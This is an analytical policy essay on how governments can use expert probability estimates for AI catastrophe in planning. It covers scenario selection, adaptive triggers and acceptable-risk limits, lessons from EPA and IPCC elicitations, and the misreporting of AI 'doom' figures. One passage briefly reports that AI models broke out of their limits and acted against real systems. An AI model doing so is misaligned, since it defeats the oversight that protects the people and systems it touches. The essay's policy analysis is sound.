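In the invented example, analysts might test staged preparation in 1,000 futures, varying the date of AGI, the length of any warning and the speed at which the government can expand its programme. They might find that the plan loses more than £40 billion in 150 futures, and that in 130 of these AGI arrives by 2035 with less than a year's warning. The government could limit these losses by training a reserve of staff now. The reserve would cut the loss from early arrival from £50 billion to £35 billion, but add £2 billion to the loss in each of the other periods.

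The officials now need a probability only to decide whether the reserve is worthwhile. It saves 15 if AGI is early and costs 2 otherwise, so it is worthwhile if early arrival is more than 2/17, or about 12%, likely. Maya, at 10%, would narrowly reject it, and Leo would accept it. The reserve also halves the plan's largest regret, from 30 to 15. With the middle period at 30%, full preparation would be the better choice only if early arrival were more than 48% likely, compared with 37.5% without the reserve. Improving a plan can therefore shrink the range of probabilities over which the experts' disagreement matters.

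The method depends on a model that links policies to outcomes. Water planners can use tested models of rivers and reservoirs, but no accepted model links AI progress to its social effects. If a model is wrong, running it a thousand times with different inputs may look thorough, but every run repeats the same mistake. Analysts should therefore vary the structure of the model as well as its inputs.

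#### Who chooses the scenarios

The most serious objection is that whoever selects the futures can influence the answer without stating any probabilities. If officials weight early, middle and late arrival equally, staged preparation has an average loss of 25 and full preparation 26.7. If an analyst then splits early arrival into two scenarios, with and without a warning, and leaves the losses unchanged, the averages become 31.25 for staged preparation and 25 for full preparation. The split makes full preparation look better without any new evidence about AI.

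This has affected real planning. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of what the government should be able to do. Official rules about which risks to consider can have the same effect. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those less likely than one in 100,000 per year.

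Mengesha and colleagues propose choosing scenarios by a stated rule. They cover four dangers: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each danger, they select three features that each have two possible values, such as whether anyone intends the harm. They then look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For each scenario, they rate the usefulness of each government capability, such as the ability to shut down an AI system that is already in use.

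In a pilot, the team compared several rules for ranking the capabilities. One counted every capability that would help without doing much harm, and another counted only those with no substitute. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top except when the team counted only capabilities that would decisively change the outcome. If that pattern is right, a government could name a lead agency for each type of AI crisis before it has agreed on any probabilities or on how cautious to be.

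The pilot is weak evidence for the ranking because the team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. Declaring the rule also doesn't remove the bias. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the more severe one, and most of its scenarios fit a world of fast AI progress better than a slow one. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that another team would have drawn up a different set, and that giving every scenario equal weight is itself a position. A commissioning body can reduce the problem by having people who disagree about AI each add scenarios, then checking whether it would still prefer the same policy after removing any one group's scenarios.

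### Adaptive plans and triggers

Staged preparation works only if the government expands it in time. An adaptive plan sets out in advance which signs officials will watch for and what they will do when they see them. Dutch flood planners and US financial supervisors have used similar plans. The RAND review argues that different policies should respond to different signs.

| Policy | What should prompt action | What the government needs beforehand |
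|---|---|---|
| Security and safety rules | A demonstrated dangerous capability, even in an unreleased model | Access to unreleased models and staff able to test them |
| Support for research and skills | Nothing; it should continue whatever the forecasts | Steady funding |
| Help for workers | Job losses or changes in wages | Unemployment insurance and retraining schemes, which take years to set up |

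Adaptive plans still require judgement about the future, though they reduce the need for an agreed date. Suppose a timely trigger would cut the loss from staged preparation from 50 to 25 if AGI is early. On Leo's probabilities, staged preparation would then beat full preparation only if the trigger had more than a 60% chance of working. An official who shares Leo's view should therefore ask how likely the trigger is to work before relying on it.

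#### Whether triggers work in time

A trigger is useful only if the time between the sign and the harm is longer than the government needs to respond. In another invented case, AI becomes dangerous when it can complete software tasks that take a person 160 hours, and the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months. The government needs three months to confirm a test result, six to pass a law and 12 to hire and train staff, or 21 months in total. Task length will double about five times in that period, so the government must set its trigger at tasks of about four hours. If the doubling time is two months, the trigger must be about seven minutes. Harmless systems would set off such a low trigger, and officials would soon learn to ignore it.

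The remedy is to do the slow work first, by passing the law and training the staff now. The government may then need only three months to confirm the result and one month to act, so it can set the trigger at 80 hours if the doubling time is four months, or 40 hours if it is two months. Officials must also be able to measure whether the trigger has been reached. For part of 2026, METR could not measure reliably above 16 hours.

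Some of the most useful signs that a plan needs revisiting are inside AI companies. The RAND review suggests that governments reassess their plans if AI systems automate more than half of AI research. Companies are best placed to measure this, but they may not want rivals or regulators to see the results.

People may also fail to act on a sign that everyone can see. The same review recommends explicit triggers for reassessment but cautions against tying them to an automatic response. It notes that AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and that no single result changed policy dramatically. It is hard to judge a threshold's importance in advance, and people can easily dispute it after AI has crossed the threshold. But if a trigger leads only to another discussion, the government may lose the time the trigger was supposed to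 save. Officials can agree beforehand on cheap, reversible steps that will follow automatically, such as more frequent testing, and set a fixed deadline for deciding on costly ones.

AI companies have tried something similar with if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt particular safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability. These commitments specify who will act and how, without predicting when. Mengesha and colleagues note that the published thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Commercial pressure also weakens the promises. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals.

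Governments are less prepared to act on warnings. In the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey of 111 national security practitioners, 59% named the speed of response as one of the most significant gaps in defences against AI threats. While 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, another 39% were sceptical. Several wrote that no framework existed for acting on a warning. Soon after the survey closed in July, developers disclosed incidents in which AI models had broken out of their limits and acted against real systems. Advocacy groups called for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. These steps may help establish what happened, but they are not a response prepared in advance.

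### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The losses in the worked example depend on values as well as facts. Experts can estimate how many people would lose their jobs or how much equipment would go out of date, but they have no special authority to say how a lost job compares with a wasted million pounds, or how much today's taxpayers should pay to protect people in 2050. If an official thinks preparing too early is only half as bad as the table assumes, the loss from full preparation when AGI is late falls from 40 to 20. Full preparation then becomes the better choice once the probability of early arrival exceeds 21%, rather than 37.5%. Two officials who accept the same forecast can therefore reasonably choose different policies.

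Touzet and colleagues apply this division of labour to the regulation of AI companies. They suggest that developers model the risks of a new system, independent experts audit the results, and a regulator compares them with a limit it set beforehand. They leave the choice of limit to policymakers. Setting the limit first matters because a regulator that has seen the estimate can choose a limit that permits a decision it has already made.

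Officials must specify which statistic the limit applies to, as well as its value. In the earlier example of an attack on the electricity grid, with related errors at each step, the average probability was about 6%, but the 90% interval reached 23%. A 10% limit on the average would permit that risk, while the same limit on the top of the interval would forbid it. Officials must also decide which benefits could justify the risk and whether the people exposed to it will share those benefits.

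#### The national security survey

The Institute for Security and Technology asked its respondents to estimate the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. It also asked them for the highest probability of catastrophe that society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

The estimates varied widely. Most respondents put the probability below 10%, but 26% put it at 10% or more. Respondents also differed in how much risk they would accept. About 35% would accept only a risk below 1%, while 26% would accept a risk of 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. Another 24% were too unsure to name a limit.

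Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Their answers compare as follows.

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The institute's main conclusion, that 61% put the risk at or above the level they consider acceptable, is correct but describes about 34 people, fewer than a third of the full sample. People in the middle row may not think the risk is too high. For example, someone who chose a range of 1% to 5% for both answers might estimate 2% and accept 4%. Fewer than half of the 56 gave a risk estimate clearly above their own limit, although the institute wrote in an appendix heading that "most experts" did. Even if the 56 had been a random sample, the true share at or above the limit could have been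 between about 48% and 73%. But the organisers recruited respondents through professional networks, which probably favoured people who already considered AI an important policy issue.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), the press release for the survey, is less careful. It gives the 61% without mentioning that the figure comes from 56 people. It also reports that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the survey, however, 33% was the median probability that respondents gave to this, and the middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 75%.

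Asking respondents for both their estimate of the risk and the risk they would accept is still a good idea, because it separates disagreements that evidence could settle from those it could not. Suppose one respondent estimates a 2% risk and would accept 1%, a second also estimates 2% but would accept 10%, and a third estimates 12% and would accept 10%. The first two agree about the size of the risk but disagree about what to tolerate, so further research on AI may not bring them together. The first and third both consider the present risk too high, but evidence that it was only 5% would satisfy the third and not the first.

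The survey results cannot determine what limit a government should adopt. About 87% of the respondents had worked for the US government, but they answered confidentially and as individuals, so voters cannot hold them to account for the figures they chose. The survey also left out the public, who would bear most of the risk. Its foreword describes how the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead, in 1942. One person may have to do both in a secret wartime project, but a government that has time to commission an elicitation can ask experts for the estimate and have a minister or legislature set the limit in public, with reasons.

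The respondents agreed far more about particular rules than about acceptable probabilities. 96% held that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% held that AI should not control nuclear command systems autonomously. The institute suggests that it may be more urgent to decide which actions to forbid regardless of the odds than to agree on a tolerable level of risk. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarine sectors all combine absolute requirements with probability estimates. Such requirements are easiest to enforce where people control the procedure. A government can keep AI out of the final decision to launch a missile, but developers do not understand their models well enough to guarantee that a model will never help someone build a weapon.

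## How estimates about AI have been reported and used

Estimates about AI often reach officials as a single figure in a headline or a speech, without the question, the range of answers or any account of who gave them. Two older elicitations, on air pollution and melting ice sheets, reached governments with more of this information. They also show how hard it is to tell whether an estimate changed a decision.

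### Twelve experts on air pollution

Avoided deaths made up 85–95% of the monetary benefits in several of EPA's analyses of its air rules, so an error in the estimated number of deaths could outweigh everything else. In 2002, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that the agency present such uncertainties as probability distributions. The elicitation on fine particles was part of EPA's response.

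EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes how experts estimated the effect of particle pollution on death rates. The organisers chose eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one medical researcher nominated by their peers. Each expert read a book of evidence and had an interview of about eight hours. The experts first discussed how particles might kill people and which studies they trusted. They then gave five percentiles for how much the US death rate would fall if average particle pollution fell by one microgram per cubic metre. Software drew each distribution as they spoke, and they adjusted it until it matched what they had said. At a later workshop they saw one another's results without names. Four privately revised their judgements, but only one of them changed any percentiles.

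EPA listed the experts' names separately from their answers, which it labelled A to L. Beside each distribution it printed the expert's probability that particles cause early deaths at all. Ten of the 12 put this at 90% or more, one at 70% and one at 35%. Seven experts' distributions assumed the link was causal, so a reader has to allow for their doubts separately. For the expert at 35%, for example, a 1% fall in deaths if the link is causal becomes an expected fall of 0.35%. A pooled result would have hidden this expert's view, since no individual changed the pooled distribution by more than 8%.

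The elicitation's influence on policy is less clear. EPA used it in its benefits analysis, and a note at the front of the study limits it to that purpose. In 2006 the agency tightened the daily limit on fine particles and kept the annual limit unchanged, and a federal court later sent the annual limit back for reconsideration. A report by the Congressional Research Service (2010) gives EPA's estimate as 1,200 to 13,000 deaths prevented a year and states that EPA revised the standard "based on these findings". But US law does not let EPA weigh costs against benefits when it sets these limits. There is good evidence that the elicitation changed the benefits analysis, but not that it led to the new limit.

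### Uncertainty as a reason to leave out the benefits

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, but continued to count the costs to industry. The agency argued that its past figures had given the public a "false sense of precision", the phrase the American Bar Association had used against elicitation in 2003. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), EPA promised to resume valuing the benefits once its models met "rigorous" standards but gave no date.

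EPA's complaint about precision may be fair, but the usual remedy is to publish a wider range, as the agency did in 2006. Leaving a benefit out of a comparison has the same effect as valuing it at zero. Carrie Jenks of Harvard University objected that the change also wrongly implies that cost estimates are more precise than benefit estimates.

The uncertainty would have to be enormous to justify ignoring the benefits of some rules. In early 2024, EPA estimated that a tighter standard for fine particles would bring net benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032, at a cost of $590 million. Even at the lower figure, EPA would have to have overstated the gross benefits about 38-fold for the costs to exceed them. By comparison, EPA's wide 2006 range for the number of deaths prevented spans a factor of only about 11. For other rules, the benefits and costs may be much closer. The January decision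 first appeared in a rule on power turbines, which contains no analysis of health benefits, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments*.

Former EPA officials disagree about how much these figures mattered. Jeff Holmstead, who ran air policy under George W. Bush, told Axios that in recent years the agency had mostly used them to win support for its rules, and that dropping them would probably not change any decision. If so, the agency was finding numbers to fit its policies. Bryan Hubbell, who worked at EPA for 27 years, thinks a range of benefits helps the agency set its broader direction and explain its standards to the public.

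Governments could make the same mistake with AI. An official who dismisses every estimate of AI risk as too uncertain to use, and then counts only the drawbacks of a precaution, is treating the risk as zero. Uncertainty can be a good reason to wait if waiting would do little harm and better evidence is coming, but the official has to show that both conditions hold.

### Ice sheets in the IPCC's sixth assessment

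In 2018, glaciologists attended two-day workshops in the United States and Britain to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Cooke and colleagues, who recalculated the weights from this study, counted 20 experts, whereas Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, count 22. The experts made separate estimates for snowfall, surface melting and the flow of ice into the sea, on each of three ice sheets, at four dates up to 2300, for warming of 2°C and of 5°C. The organisers specified temperatures rather than carbon emissions so that the experts would not have to judge how strongly the climate responds to emissions.

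The experts also estimated how likely one process was to reach an extreme value if another did. Including these links raised the results by roughly 15%. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019) reports that a total rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 lay within the 90% interval for high emissions, so its probability in the pooled distribution was at least 5%. Two metres is more than twice the upper value in the IPCC's previous assessment.

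The IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021, had four probability distributions for sea-level rise. Two came from comparisons of many ice-sheet models, one from a single model in which tall ice cliffs can collapse, and one from the elicitation. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) explains that the assessment combined them into probability boxes instead of averaging them. For each percentile, a box runs from the lowest value across the distributions to the highest. If the lowest and highest values for the 83rd percentile are 1.0 and 1.5 metres, the box covers everything between them, and its width shows how far the methods disagree.

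The authors had medium confidence in the narrow box formed by the model comparisons, and they took the "likely" range from it. Adding the cliff model and the elicitation produced a wider box, in which they had low confidence. The summary for policymakers shows the upper 83rd percentile of the wider box, for very high emissions, as a dashed line. In the caption, the IPCC calls this a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" and states that it is not part of the likely range. These labels make readers less likely to mistake the tail for the scientists' main forecast. In an article on RealClimate (2021), a co-author of an expert survey that the IPCC also used welcomed the inclusion of expert judgement and pointed out that this uncertainty could only raise the estimates.

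In 2007 the IPCC refused to give a likely range for sea-level rise because it could not assess how fast the ice would flow. Some readers thought this courageous, but others may have planned around the partial figures in the tables. The 2013 report did give a likely range, intended to have about a two-thirds chance of containing the truth. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the range without help from an IPCC author. Four treated it as a 90% range, and none read it as intended. Treating it as a 90% range implies about a 5% chance of a rise above the top of the range, instead of the intended chance of about 17%.

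New Jersey's 2019 assessment used the elicitation to set the upper end of its projections. After the sixth assessment, the US government lowered its highest scenario for 2100 from 2.5 metres to 2.0. An IPCC special report in 2019 advised people planning critical infrastructure to consider results from expert elicitation, and said those whose plans are easy to change could use the likely range. Kopp and colleagues, many of whom worked on the IPCC reports, acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the new presentation improves coastal planning.

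### Why "likely" misleads

The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. But when the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public what "very likely" meant, the average answer was 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). In one experiment, people's interpretations differed from the official definitions even when they had access to them. Interpretations also varied with people's ideology.

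Budescu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. People interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, which made strong conclusions seem weaker and remote dangers seem more likely. Some participants saw the number beside the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their interpretations were closer to the official meanings, varied less, and distinguished the terms more clearly, according to Budescu's summary for an IPCC (2016) meeting. Putting numbers in the text therefore works better than relying on a glossary at the back of a report.

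Using numbers instead of words is even more important for AI catastrophes, because many of the estimates would fall under one term. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers 0 to 10%, which includes both median estimates of AI-caused extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A government whose break-even probability is 4% could not tell from the phrase whether to act. Replacing the IPCC's terms with ordinary English would not help, because members of EPA's Science Advisory Board differed by four orders of magnitude on what probability "likely" meant.

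### How 5% became a headline

In January 2024, many headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure was the median answer to an AI Impacts survey question that also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", as Scientific American reports. Some respondents may therefore have been thinking of a future in which humanity survives but is disempowered.

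The headlines also reported a median without its spread. A reader could easily conclude that researchers agreed on 5%, when many had given at least 10% and many others much less than 5%. A longer but accurate headline would be "Half of AI researchers surveyed see at least a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment."

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Without that detail, a minister who accepts the 5% can't tell whether to spend money on screening DNA orders, securing AI models or something else.

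Politicians also quote figures that don't come from surveys. Lina Khan, for example, gave a personal estimate of a 15% chance of doom while she was chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Her remark and the headlines show that such numbers are easy to repeat, which may be why people presume they are influential, but neither shows that a probability changed a law.

Organisations that run careful surveys can lose important details in their own summaries. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its LEAP paper, which had reported a predicted vote share as a probability. In February 2026, it published a blog post on when AI would match a group of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median dates were 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public, and the post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What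 Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many superforecasters who gave early dates thought such a result would mean little. They pointed out that the test includes many questions on weather, sport and finance, where AI has better access to data, and that with enough attempts some system would match the group by luck.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down their replacement, and the blog post did mention that the milestone's significance was disputed. The criticism is still useful because an official deciding whether to replace human forecasters with AI would need the reasons more than the date.

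### A remark becomes world news

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher's warning that AI had a "more than 10%" chance of wiping out humanity became world news. Scribner (2026) wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that AI researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" of this within the next decade. A non-zero chance could be 50% or one in a billion. "Acknowledged" also suggests that the researchers had admitted an established fact, when they were giving a disputed judgement.

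The coverage treated the researcher's remark as if it were the result of an expert elicitation. The remark meets only the last of EPA's five requirements, that the output be a number, and barely meets that, since "more than 10%" has no upper limit. There was no agreed question, protocol or summary of evidence, and no interviewer to ask how the researcher might be wrong. The warning may still be right, and someone inside a leading AI company may know things that outsiders don't, but an official can't tell from the figure how much it rests on such knowledge.

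Scribner's article also lists other people's estimates of the probability of doom. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, gives 99.99%, and Elon Musk gives about 20%. Dario Amodei gives 10–25% for a "catastrophic outcome". The AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives 10–20% but told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

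Anyone can pick a number from a list like this to fit a policy. A campaigner for a ban can quote Yampolskiy, and an opponent can quote LeCun. Structured surveys do not entirely prevent this, since the campaigner could cite the 25% median from the Summit on Existential Security and the opponent could cite the superforecasters' 0.38%. A government can guard against this by deciding which groups to consult, and how it will use their answers, before it sees the numbers.

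The article's chart could mislead readers in another way. It shows experts' estimates from Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, including a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. In that study, $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, but in an article about how AI could kill everyone, a reader might well mistake 21.5% for the chance of extinction.

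The next day, Chivers (2026) published *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. One of those supporters was Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That statement contains no probability or date, and it is about loss of control, which humanity could survive. The headline also presents one tail of opinion as a consensus, because it leaves out pioneers, such as LeCun, who had no reason to reaffirm a warning they disagreed with.

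### Petitions and opinion polls

Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the automation of AI research. They called the danger of losing control "a real risk" but gave no probability, and warned that the effect of automation on the pace of progress is hard to predict.

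The number of signatures shows that many insiders want this option, which is useful political information. It can't be converted into a probability, because the statement doesn't record how many employees declined to sign, and a signatory might think the danger 1% or 50% likely. The signatories' interests are also mixed, since a slowdown could cost their companies money or protect them from competitors. But research into ways of slowing AI is fairly cheap, so an official might support it at a much lower probability of harm than would justify an actual slowdown.

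Opinion polls have the same limitation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Such an answer depends on both what a researcher believes about the danger and how much progress they think is worth giving up to avoid it, so two researchers who agree on the probability can give opposite answers.

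### Official documents

Governments have mostly avoided publishing probabilities for AI catastrophes. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of scientists writes for governments, reviews evidence on what AI can do. According to Scribner, its 2026 edition concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The 2025 edition described expert opinion on future systems in words, saying that some experts consider a loss of control implausible and others consider it likely. This shows the disagreement, but readers have to guess what "likely" means and how many experts hold each view. The report could borrow from the IPCC by printing the results of several elicitations side by side, with a low-confidence label and the question each group answered.

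Britain's National Risk Register requires an estimate of likelihood for each risk, but the national security assessment it is based on leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Mengesha and colleagues add that both documents treat AI as a chronic influence on other dangers rather than as a possible sudden crisis. A minister might therefore conclude from the absence of an AI catastrophe in the register that officials consider one improbable, when the rules may have excluded it. The government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five possible worlds without giving probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues object that it does not specify what the government would need to be able to do in each.

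The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to requiring elicitation. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model that poses a higher level of risk than any they have built. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on surveys and forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions. It is hard to tell whether these estimates have changed a company's plans, because companies publish much less than they report to the EU's AI Office.

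### A staff survey in a safety decision

AI companies sometimes use their employees' judgement to decide which safeguards a model needs. In November 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.5 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which would have required stricter safeguards. Automated tests were no longer enough to determine this, so the company also surveyed 18 of its heaviest internal users. None thought the model could fully automate the work.

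Anthropic cited the survey in its published safety assessment, so in this case the link between judgement and decision is on record. The respondents had relevant knowledge from working with the model every day, but they also worked for a company that wanted to release it. The sample was small, at 18 people. Even if they had been chosen at random, a result of none out of 18 would be compatible with up to about 15% of such users holding the opposite view.

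The yes-or-no format may have hidden more information than the small sample did. If all 18 people had privately thought there was a 30% chance that the model could do the job, they would all have answered "no". A company could learn much more from the same people by asking each for a probability in private, testing them with seed questions about the model's performance on real tasks, and having outsiders review the results.

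### Questions to ask of any quoted estimate

1. What exactly did people estimate, and by what date? "Catastrophe" can mean $100 billion in losses or the death of everyone.
2. Did they answer a set question, or did a journalist pick up a remark? If it was a remark, ask what evidence the speaker has.
3. Is the figure a probability? It may be a share of respondents, a predicted vote or the number of people who want a policy.
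4. Is it a median, a mean or one end of a range? Ask for the middle half of the answers and for the most sceptical and most worried groups.
5. Who took part, how did the organisers find them, and what do they stand to gain?
6. Does the figure depend on an assumption, such as rapid AI progress? If so, how likely is the assumption?
7. Would a different wording or answer format have changed the result? The organisers may have tested this.
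8. When did people answer, and which AI systems have appeared since?
9. Have these people been right about similar questions? Success in predicting test scores says little about extinction.
10. Who chose to quote this estimate, and which one would their opponents quote?
11. Which decision depends on it? If the decision would be the same at half the figure and at double, further argument about the number is a waste of time.
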